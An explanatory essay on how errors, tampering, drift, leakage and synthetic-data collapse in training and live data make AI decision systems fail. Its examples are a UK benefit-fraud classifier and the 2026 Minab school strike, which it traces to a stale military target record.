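# How weak data security and poor data management create risks in AI systems

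## What an AI decision system depends on

In an AI decision system, a trained model's output makes or shapes a decision about people or actions. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, hospitals to rank scans by urgency, and governments to choose which tax returns or benefit claims an official should check. The model's behaviour comes mostly from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. The model depends on the data its developers trained it on, the data it receives for each new case, and the hardware that stores and processes both. Any of these can go wrong through neglect, accident or attack. When that happens, the system will usually still return an answer in the ordinary form, such as a score or a paragraph of text, with no error message.

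### A model that flags benefit claims

In Britain, people who apply for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the financial year 2024–25. Some requests are fraudulent, and DWP uses a model to help detect them. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of this tool, describes a classifier, which labels each request as either high risk of fraud or not. A member of staff reviews the high-risk requests and decides whether to pay.

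Data collection starts with the claimants, who give their date of birth, their household and any illness when they apply. DWP does not disclose which of these answers the model uses. Each past case then needs a label, which is the answer the model is trained to give. DWP explains in an undated data protection assessment that the model was trained on older claims that a fraud investigator had already judged to be fraudulent or not. The label records the investigator's judgement, so if the investigator was wrong, the label is wrong too, and nothing in the dataset identifies the error.

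After training, developers test the model, usually by counting how often its answers match the labels on cases held back from training. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) points out that this assumes the cases met in real use follow the same distribution as the training cases, which they often do not. The held-back cases also carry the same investigators' verdicts, so if the model has learned to repeat the investigators' mistakes, the test counts those mistakes as correct answers.

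DWP also tests the model in live use by sending staff a mixture of high-risk requests and randomly chosen ones, without telling them which is which or that a model picked any of them. In 2024–25, this test showed that the model was about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection. But DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model referred people in some age groups more often although those referrals were less often correct, so DWP decided to retrain it.

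In deployment, the Universal Credit system passes the live claim data to the model, which returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. In a letter to a parliamentary committee in December 2025, DWP put the model's direct savings at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. The median delay is one day for people whom the model flags and staff then approve. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) describes how the department is now also testing a model that picks existing claims for review, again with staff making every decision. Staff review protects against a wrong score, but it protects less well against a wrong record because the reviewer may be looking at the same record.

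### What training does

DWP's accounts for 2021–22, which The Independent reported in 2022, described an algorithm that "builds a model based on historic fraud and error data". Building a model means adjusting its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. DWP withholds its model's architecture, but the simplest classifier of this type is enough to show the procedure.

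Each fact about a claim becomes a number *x*, for example 1 if the claimant's bank account is new and 0 if it is old. The model multiplies each fact by its own weight *w*, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability *p* between 0 and 1. Training begins with arbitrary weights. The training program takes one example, computes *p*, compares it with the label *y* (1 for fraud, 0 for honest) and changes each weight slightly:

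new *w* = old *w* + *η* × (*y* − *p*) × *x*

Here *η* is the step size, a small number that the developers choose. Suppose *η* is 0.1, the account is new, and the model gives a probability of 0.5. The weight for new accounts then rises by 0.05 if the label is "fraud" and falls by 0.05 if it is "honest". The program repeats this over all the examples, usually many times, until the error on them stops shrinking.

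The formula includes the label but doesn't account for whether it is true, so a wrong label moves the weight in the wrong direction. Any pattern in the examples can end up in the weights, whether it reflects the world, investigators' habits or tampering. Deleting a bad record from the database after training does not change the weights. To remove its influence, the developers have to retrain the model or correct it in some other way.

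Large neural networks learn by the same principle, but with billions of weights and a longer calculation to work out how much each one contributed to the error. For language models, the unit of data is the token, a word or piece of a word. Developers start with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text. Shorter stages, called post-training, then use selected examples and ratings to shape the model's behaviour, such as how it answers questions and which requests it refuses. The label in pretraining is the next token in the text, so no investigator supplies it. A false sentence on a web page therefore serves as a training example just as a true one does, and the collections contain trillions of tokens, far more than any staff could read. A benefits office that used a language model to summarise claimants' letters would depend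 on all that text as well as on its own files.

### Security, management and quality

Security specialists usually define data security by three properties. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means nobody has altered it without authority. Availability means authorised people can access the data when they need it.

For the benefits model, theft of the claims database would be a failure of confidentiality. Theft of the model might be one too, because an attacker may be able to extract personal training data from it (Steimers and Schneider, 2022, *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*). An intruder who changed investigators' verdicts would break integrity. DWP had a failure of availability in November 2026, although nobody has linked it to the Advances model. According to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says*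 (2026), systems went offline on 27 November after a cyber-attack, and three days later claimants still could not make or update claims online. The department had no evidence of data loss, but an outage of this kind can leave a system with stale data when it comes back, because people whose circumstances change in the meantime cannot update their records online.

Data security is the work of protecting these three properties. Data management is broader and covers how an organisation collects, labels, stores, updates, documents and deletes its data. Data quality is how accurate, complete, current and representative the data is for its intended use. The three overlap, and writers often conflate them. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), for example, defines integrity as the "reliability and consistency" of data, models and processes, which is much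 broader than freedom from unauthorised change. European data protection law distinguishes them more clearly. The principles that Steimers and Schneider list from the General Data Protection Regulation include accuracy, a limit on storage time, and, as a single principle, integrity and confidentiality.

Integrity and quality are treated separately because data can have one without the other. For example, an investigator might wrongly record an honest claim as fraud, and the department might then digitally sign the file. A digital signature is a code computed from the file's contents with a secret key, and it no longer matches if anyone changes even one character. Security agencies recommended such signatures for AI data in their joint guidance of 2025. If the signature still matches years later, it proves that the file is the one the department signed. The file has kept its integrity, but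 its quality is poor because it still records an honest claim as fraud. Cryptography can't correct that error, which was in the file before the department signed it.

Data can be accurate and secure but still poorly managed. DWP's data protection assessment sets a retention period of 14 months for the model's training data and identifies a risk that the department might keep data longer to defend itself against future legal claims. A record in its fifteenth month may be accurate, unaltered and securely stored, but the department would have no right to hold it under its own policy. Deleting the record would correct this management failure but might make the training data slightly worse. A breach of data integrity can also improve data quality, as when a clerk who has no permission to edit a file corrects a wrong date of birth in it.

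### Faults and attacks

Data can be wrong with or without an attacker. The European Defence Agency's guideline makes roughly this distinction, listing attacks under security risks and functional failure, human error and bad design under safety risks. Almost every stage of the benefits example is exposed to both kinds of risk. The cases in the table are illustrations, not reported incidents.

| Stage | Fault without an adversary | Attack |
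| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | The form has no place for irregular earnings | A fraud ring files many claims with the same invented details |
| Labelling | An investigator enters the wrong verdict | An insider marks accomplices' claims as honest |
| Training | A script drops a month of claims | An intruder alters the training file (data poisoning) |
| Testing | Test cases duplicate training cases, so the score is too high | An intruder deletes the test cases that the model fails |
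| Use | The address on file is two years old | A claimant uploads a forged document |
| Hardware | A chip returns a wrong number with no error signal (silent data corruption) | An attacker changes a stored weight |

The distinction matters because random errors, unlike chosen ones, tend to cancel one another. In a set of 10,000 past claims, for example, 1,000 might involve a new bank account, and 100 of those (10%) might be fraudulent, compared with 180 (2%) of the other 9,000. A new account would then be a useful warning sign. If 100 of the 10,000 labels are wrong at random, about ten of the errors fall on new-account claims and raise the apparent fraud rate there from 10% to about 10.8%. The other ninety raise the apparent rate elsewhere from 2% to about 3%. The contrast is weaker, but a model trained on these labels would still treat new accounts as riskier.

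An insider who could change 100 labels would concentrate the changes in one group rather than scatter them. If the insider relabels the 100 new-account frauds as honest, the apparent fraud rate for new accounts drops to zero, below everyone else's. Training on these labels then makes a new account count as evidence of honesty. The overall error rate is 1%, the same as if the changes were scattered, and that is the figure a routine quality report would probably give.

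More data reduces the effect of random errors, but not of deliberate changes to a fixed share of the records. When errors are independent and average zero, the error in an average over *n* records shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times the data halves it. If somebody shifts a fixed share *s* of the records by an amount *d*, the average moves by *s* × *d* regardless of the dataset's size. Tests can also miss an attack more easily than a random fault, because a random fault appears in a test sample about as often as in real use, while an attacker can target a case that testers are unlikely to try.

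Many faults are not random, so they don't average out. If investigators are quicker to suspect one group of claimants, their wrong verdicts are all biased against that group, and the damage resembles that of an attack even though nobody intended it. Averaging also helps only during training. When the model scores a single claim, it uses only that claimant's record, so no other records can offset a mistyped figure.

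Attackers can also put false data into a system without breaking in. DWP's fairness assessment notes that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may share characteristics with legitimate requests from a particular group. These deliberate errors enter the live data because the department stores exactly what the applicant typed. They may also harm honest people in the group that the fraudsters imitate, whose requests now look more suspicious.

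### Where risk classifications place these problems

Steimers and Schneider, who work at a German institute for occupational safety, sort the sources of AI risk into two blocks. The ethical block covers fairness, privacy and the degree of automation. The other block covers reliability and robustness, and includes security and system hardware. They drew up their list from the research literature, and added hardware after they checked the list against investigations of fatal accidents and found that hardware weaknesses had caused some of them.

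For the much larger MIT *AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications and sorted them in two ways. The first classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether they are intentional, and whether they arise before or after deployment. The second divides them into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The researchers needed both because narrow categories such as "Noisy Training Data" did not fit the broad causal ones. Security vulnerabilities and attacks, a subdomain that includes hardware, account for 7% of the entries, and lack of capability or robustness for 9%. These percentages measure how often the source documents list a kind of risk, not how often it causes harm.

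Poor data has no subdomain of its own. A wrong fraud verdict in the training set could fall under unequal performance across groups, lack of robustness or, if an insider planted it, security. It doesn't clearly fit the causal scheme either, which places 13% of risks before deployment and 62% after, because a wrong verdict enters the data before deployment and harms a claimant afterwards. One could equally attribute the resulting bad decision to the investigator or to the model.

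Lists like these are useful for checking that a risk assessment has not left something out, as the hardware episode shows. They do not show how a wrong record leads to a wrong decision, how many wrong records it takes, or whether the usual tests would reveal them. Tan and colleagues go somewhat further by linking "first-order" risks, which arise from a system's data and design, to the "second-order" harms that follow in the world, but they leave assessing those risks to future work. An outsider could not assess them for the Advances model, because DWP withholds its accounts of how it cleaned the training data and how complete that data is.

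## Errors, gaps and drift in training data

Training data can cause a model to learn the wrong patterns even when nobody has tampered with the data. Five such faults each change what a model learns in a different way, and the usual test on held-out data can miss any of them.

| Fault | Example in a benefit-fraud model | Why a test on held-back cases may miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels | An investigator marks an honest claim as fraud | The held-back cases carry the same investigators' verdicts |
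| Missing groups or situations | The past claims include no self-employed people | The held-back cases include none either |
| Data drift | After training, many more honest claimants open new bank accounts | The held-back cases date from before the change |
| Leakage | The same claim is in both the training file and the test file | The model has already seen the answer |
| Training on earlier models' output | A language model writes extra example claims, hardly any of them unusual | Unusual claims are too few to move the average score |

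### Data cascades

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who built AI for uses such as cancer detection, lending and wildlife protection. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The researchers defined a data cascade as a series of compounding events in which a data problem causes harm at later stages, often long after it began. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% two or more in a single project.

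These percentages don't show how common cascades are in AI projects generally, because they rest on people's own accounts from 2020 and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts. The individual cases are more informative. In one, collaborators changed the format of a medical robotics dataset without understanding how it was used, and the team lost four months of data. In others, field workers who got no extra pay for recording data made some of it up. A wildlife team in India trained a model to predict where poachers would strike. The team learned that most past attacks were missing from the data only after deployment, when patrollers disputed the model's predictions.

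The interviewees mostly judged their data by the finished model's accuracy. As Sambasivan and colleagues point out, accuracy measures how well a model fits a dataset, and a model can fit a narrow or mistaken dataset perfectly.

### Wrong labels

A label can be wrong because someone made a mistake or because the right answer was a matter of judgement. One interviewee, who worked on credit assessment in India, estimated that 10–15% of insurers' past decisions to accept or reject claims were wrong. The team could not correct them because nobody could establish what the right decisions were. A model trained on those decisions learns to predict what the insurers decided, including their mistakes.

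Wrong labels also distort the test. Suppose a test has two classes, fraud and honest, and a share *h* of its labels are wrong at random. A model with true accuracy *a* gets a point when both it and the label are right, and also when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

If *h* is 5%, a perfect model scores 95%. A model that is really 96% accurate scores 91.4%, and one that is 94% accurate scores 89.6%, so a true gap of 2 points shrinks to 1.8. Random errors shrink every gap by the factor 1 − 2*h*, but the better model still scores higher.

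When labelling errors follow a pattern, a worse model can score higher than a better one. Suppose the 5% of labels that are wrong all belong to honest claims from people with irregular earnings, whom investigators tend to suspect, and that these claims were wrongly labelled fraudulent. A model that had learned to flag these claims too, and matched the other labels, would score 100%, while a model that classified every claim correctly would score 95%.

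Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. Their software compared each label with the prediction of a model that had not trained on that item, and flagged the disagreements most likely to be label errors. Five paid online workers then checked each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked a sample. About half of the flagged labels proved wrong, which put the average error rate at 3.3% or more. The rate ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of doodles, and was almost 6% for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

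The true figure for ImageNet may be much higher. When experts checked 1,000 images that the software had not flagged, they judged 16% to be mislabelled, and the researchers concluded that about 20% of the whole set was mislabelled. More than half of that 16%, though, showed both the labelled object and another from the list of categories, and some people would not call those errors.

Newer tests, written for language models, have the same problem. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate by Gema and colleagues that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, contain errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examines MedCalc, which tests how well models work out clinical scores from patients' notes. An automated audit flagged 279 of its 1,047 test answers (26.6%) as likely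 errors. GPT-4 had helped to produce the answers. In one case it had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, and in another, faulty code had counted part of a coma score twice.

AI judges now do much of this auditing, and they disagree about what counts as an error. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of a test set in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. One AI judge confirmed errors in 191 of 450 suspicious pairs, at least two of three judges agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. Confirmed errors therefore make up between 0.4% and 2.2% of the set's 8,552 pairs, depending on how many judges must agree.

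Correcting errors in a test usually changes models' scores more than their ranking. Northcutt and colleagues found that the order of 34 image models barely changed on the corrected ImageNet set. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports a similar result for twelve language models on medical questions: removing 125 questions that an AI auditor had flagged raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the order only by separating two tied models. However, Gema and colleagues found that errors did affect the rankings in the MMLU subjects with the most errors. A developer choosing between two models can therefore often tolerate a few per cent of bad labels, but a hospital measuring how often a model is wrong needs more accurate ones.

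### Missing groups and situations

In the simple classifier described earlier, each training step changes a weight by *η* × (*y* − *p*) × *x*. If no past claim came from a self-employed person, the *x* for self-employment is always 0, so the change is always 0. The weight stays at its arbitrary starting value however long training lasts, and that value affects the score when a self-employed person does apply. Large networks have no single weight for self-employment, but they also have to extrapolate to self-employed applicants from people who may be quite different.

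An average score can hide a model's poor performance on a small group even when the test includes that group. If a model is right about 95% of most people but only 60% of a group that makes up 1% of the cases, its overall accuracy is 94.65%. Few people would notice that this is about a third of a percentage point below 95%.

Gaps often come from collecting data where it is easiest to collect. Sambasivan and colleagues describe eye-disease models that were trained on clean images and failed in clinics when images had specks of dust on them. A US clean-energy team trained a model on satellite images of the Northeast but could not use it in the team's target area, where the terrain, clouds and pollution were different. Gaps can also come from deliberately dropping awkward cases. One study on diagnosing autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so its test probably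 overstated the model's performance.

Finding a gap in a dataset requires knowledge from outside it. The patrollers knew where poachers went, and no statistic computed from the recorded attacks could have revealed the unrecorded ones. Tan and colleagues recommend testing a chatbot on misspellings and dialects as well as on held-back examples, but someone still has to think of each dialect to test.

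### Drift

Drift can affect data that was accurate and complete when the developers collected it. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, 1,000 involved a new bank account and 100 of those were fraudulent, a rate of 10%. Suppose a bank then closes its branches and many honest customers switch to another bank. If 3,000 of the next 10,000 claims involve new accounts, and 100 of those are fraudulent, the rate has dropped to 3.3%. The model still treats a new account as a sign of a 10% risk, so it sends far more honest people for review. An outdated record about one claimant is a different problem, because the model may be sound even though its input is wrong.

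Sambasivan and colleagues distinguish drift by its cause. Equipment can drift, as when wind moves a traffic camera and a model that detects violations stops working. The surroundings can also change. A model that found landslides by comparing images from before and after could mistake new houses or roads for landslides. Drift also occurs when people change their behaviour or governments change the rules. One interviewee said that a model of the COVID-19 pandemic built on day 1 would have needed entirely different assumptions by day 100. These drifts are among the cascades that began when a system came into contact with the physical world. Such cascades were the most common type, reported by 54.7% of interviewees. They also took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after deployment.

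*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and their British, Australian and New Zealand partners, lists drift as one of three main areas of data risk, along with the data supply chain and deliberate tampering. The guidance places drift only in the last two stages of a system's life, deployment and operation, so testing before launch cannot rule it out.

Testing in live use can detect drift only if somebody finds out the right answers. A fraud team that investigates only the claims its model flags will find the honest people who were wrongly flagged but not the frauds the model missed. DWP avoids this problem by also sending staff some randomly chosen requests, although this means checking more honest people. A few of the interviewees monitored their incoming data and retrained when performance fell. Some also added noise to their training images so that the model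 would work better on poor ones.

### Leakage between test and training data

Leakage occurs when a model has access, during training or testing, to information it would not have when making a real prediction. As a result, the model performs better in testing than it will in use.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leakage into eight types. The simplest is having no separate test set. Duplicates that appear in both the training and test sets are harder to spot, as are different images of the same patient split between the two sets, which let a model recognise the patient instead of the disease. An input can reveal the answer, as in one study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients took drugs for it. Leakage also occurs when developers test a forecasting model on cases older than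 some of its training data, because the model has already learned from data later than the events it is predicting.

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields that together had found leakage in 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Both counts are lower bounds, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. The counts can't be converted to error rates, because many of the reviews do not say how many papers they examined. Among those that do, the share of papers with leakage ranges from 18 of 122 in one review of neuroimaging to all 17 in one of satellite imaging.

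The two researchers reanalysed studies that predict civil wars to see how much difference leakage makes. They found errors in four of 12 papers that shared their code and data. These were the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Correcting the errors removed the advantage in three of the papers and shrank it from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. One of the four had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so its test data was no longer independent of its training data.

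Language models have made leakage harder to prevent, because their developers train them on huge collections of web text and many tests are on the web. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explained why the company had abandoned a leading programming test. The test had 500 problems from public software projects, each reviewed by three experts. OpenAI found that every leading model it tried could reproduce the original human fix for at least some of the problems, so the models had probably seen them in training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that one of its models did not reliably solve, and found that the automatic checks rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test.

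Leakage raises the score and faulty checks lower it, so a score can look plausible even when both errors are present. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models went from solving 23.3% of its public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that test too, according to its *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*.

### Training on the output of earlier models

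Developers now train new language models partly on web text that earlier models wrote. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a projection that AI may have written or altered some of the text on as many as 74% of the pages that search engines newly index. That would include pages that a person wrote and a model polished.

Models can deteriorate when each generation learns from the output of the last. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named this problem model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Rare cases disappear first. Suppose a finding appears in one of every 1,000 medical reports, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new reports. The chance that none of them mentions the finding is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If that happens and the next model trains only on those reports, it can't learn that the finding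 exists, and later models in the chain won't recover it. Over many generations, the output narrows to a few common patterns. Models also learn imperfectly, which adds other errors, including text that the original model would never have produced.

The researchers tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model, training each generation on the previous one's output. The models got worse at predicting real text. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor.

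*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of using each model generation's output as training data. The output either replaced the previous dataset or was added to all the data collected so far. With models of 9 to 125 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, replacement made the error grow with each generation, while accumulation kept it level or reduced it. Because accumulation also meant more data, the researchers ran a control in which the replacement datasets grew at the same rate, and those models still got worse. Keeping the original dataset protected the models even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written its stories.

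A simple linear model shows why accumulation works. Under replacement, each generation adds its own estimation error to all the previous ones, so the squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations. Under accumulation, the *i*-th batch is only 1/*i* of the data, so its errors shift the result by about 1/*i* and add about 1/*i*² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the squared error stays bounded however many generations follow. Accumulation gave weaker protection to a model that generated images of faces. Its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

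*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) presents a mathematical result that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This result and that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues can both hold, despite seeming to conflict, because the two papers measure different things. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on real data alone, and counts a lasting disadvantage as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing from one generation to the next, which it need not do even if the model stays somewhat worse than one trained on real data.

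This kind of confusion is common. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and two teams who disagreed about whether the same graph showed collapse. The paper argues that the catastrophic predictions mostly assume that developers throw away their old data, which the leading laboratories don't do. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so this is not an independent assessment of them. But even this paper treats the loss of rare cases as a real threat.

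Rare cases matter most in fields such as medicine. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained several generations of models on medical text and images, with each new generation trained only on the previous one's output. In one experiment with 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200 by the fourth generation, and masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sampled reports. The rate of false reassurance, where a model misses a dangerous condition and reports that all is well, tripled to 40%.

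Some common measures would not have detected the damage. In a set of eye-clinic notes, the vocabulary more than tripled, which would normally count as a gain in diversity. But the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer. The models also grew more confident about their own synthetic text as they became worse at predicting real notes. A hospital that tested a new model on recent records, many written by an older model, might therefore wrongly conclude that the new model was better.

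This was the replacement design, the worst case, and part of the work used GPT-2, a model from 2019. Hospitals don't delete their old records, but drift gives them a reason to train on recent ones, and 31.5% of US hospitals had already deployed generative AI in clinical work. If models draft most new notes and no doctor corrects them, a developer who retrains on the last two years of notes to keep up with drift moves closer to the replacement case. He et al. found that mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved diversity. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) similarly concludes that a high enough share of real data is critical to stability.

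### Whether scale cures poor data

People who build large models sometimes argue that errors in the data stop mattering with enough data and a big enough model. This is largely true of random label errors. If a share *h* of the labels are wrong at random and a group's true fraud rate is *p*, its labelled fraud rate is *p*(1 − 2*h*) + *h*. As long as *h* is below 50%, this is above 50% exactly when *p* is, so a model with enough examples will still learn which groups are mostly fraudulent. The differences between groups shrink by the factor 1 − 2*h*, so developers need roughly 1/(1 − 2*h*)² times as many examples to detect them. That is about 1.2 times as many if 5% of the labels are wrong, and 2.8 times if 20% are.

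The probabilities remain distorted even with unlimited data. If 5% of labels are flipped at random, a group with a true fraud rate of 2% appears to have a rate of 6.8%. A department that reviewed every claim with a risk above 5% would review that whole group, even though its true rate is below the threshold.

Scale does not remove errors that follow a pattern, and Northcutt and colleagues found that the errors in their test sets were mainly of that kind. For example, a tiger is much more likely to be confused with a cheetah than with a CD player. A larger model can learn such a pattern more exactly. On the ImageNet images whose labels the workers had corrected, NASNet ranked first of 34 models by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last to first. The effect is probably smaller than this suggests, because the researchers had used ResNet-50,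 a model related to ResNet-18, to pick out the suspicious images, and this favoured models that make similar predictions.

Recent language models show the opposite tendency. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) flagged test questions that stronger models get "wrong" more often than weaker ones. Of these, 81% had a wrong or debatable answer key, compared with 3% of the other questions. *From Small to Large* describes 94 medical questions for which none of its twelve models gave the keyed answer and at least eight gave the same other answer. An auditor found fault with 59 of them.

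The two results are compatible. The image models learned from ImageNet's labels, which people produced in much the same way as the test labels, so better models picked up more of the labellers' habits. A language model learns medicine from many different texts, most of which don't repeat a mistake in one exam's answer key. Scale helps when the added data is independent of the error. If the whole literature repeats a mistake, or the exam has leaked into the training data, a stronger model will probably reproduce the wrong answer more reliably.

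Adding more data doesn't fix a fault if the new data has the same fault. A model learns little about patients elsewhere from another million scans from one hospital, and it can't learn what happened after a rule change from more claims made before the change. He et al. generated larger volumes of synthetic medical text, but the extra volume did not prevent collapse.

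## Outdated or wrong records at the point of decision

A model trained on accurate and representative data can still give a harmful answer if it reads a wrong record about the case it is assessing. In the earlier benefits example, the fraud rate was 10% for claims with new bank accounts and 2% for the others. Suppose a claimant opened an account three years ago but the department's file still marks it as new. A model that has learned both rates exactly will assign this claimant a 10% fraud risk instead of the correct 2%. The model cannot detect the mistake because its input is the same as for someone whose account really is new. Retraining can correct for data drift, but it would not help here because the weights are already right.

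The record in this example is stale, meaning it was once true. Stale entries accumulate in any database that nobody checks. If 2% of entries go out of date each year, 18% are wrong after ten years. Records can also be mismatched. Organisations often combine databases by matching names and dates of birth, but two people can share both. A group of 1,000 people with the same name contains about 500,000 possible pairs. If their births are spread evenly over 50 years, each pair has a 1 in 18,262 chance of sharing a date of birth, so a program that matches only on name and date of birth would confuse about 27 pairs. Records can also be incomplete, for example when one office learns that a claimant has moved but never tells the office that runs the model.

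A reviewer can catch these errors only by checking the record against another source, such as the claimant or a recent photograph. That takes time, and organisations often buy AI systems to save time.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an air strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. School staff had called parents to collect their children after bombs began falling on Tehran that morning, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two US cruise missiles hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

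Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. The UN mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives Newsweek's figures of 156 dead and 120 children without a source. Iranian state media have published several totals, including 168, at least 175, and 168 children plus 14 adults.

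The school building once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, uses satellite images to date the school's separation from the base. A wall divided them by 2015, the school had a separate entrance by early 2016, and Google Earth showed an outdoor play area by 2017. Yet US military records still labelled the site as an IRGC facility when the war began, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review who spoke to Bloomberg, whose investigation EconoTimes summarised.

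### How the record stayed wrong

Almost everything known about the error comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists, although several news organisations have separately reported the main points. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets, and each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. The school's entry was probably the responsibility of either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East. One person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the staff.

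The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. One analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

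According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were all in place, so the age of the imagery alone would not explain the mistake. The label was apparently older than the imagery, and the people who looked at the imagery either missed the changes or accepted the label.

Intelligence officers are supposed to check older target data against newer imagery, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried by Oman Observer. Wrong data often produces no warning, but in this case the platform that staff used to develop targets had built-in alerts that repeatedly reminded them to re-verify old intelligence, according to three sources in a CNN story relayed by The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings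 before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen's follow-up for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals, which could have caught the error independently. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that its staff knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the office's staff, and its work on updating the list stopped. Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked their absence partly to staff cuts. But the shortage of skilled people began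 before these cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people for targeting jobs.

### Maven and the time left for checking

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to bring AI into military operations. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar and documents. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets on the map, and another algorithm ranks the aircraft or missiles available to strike them. Users could question the data in ordinary language through a language model, which was Anthropic's Claude at the time of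 the strike.

Accounts differ on what Maven did in Minab. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026, Semafor) argues that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended the school site, among others, for attack on the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff placed too much confidence in such recommendations. Both accounts can be true, because analysts may have added the site to the list years ago and Maven may then have selected it from there.

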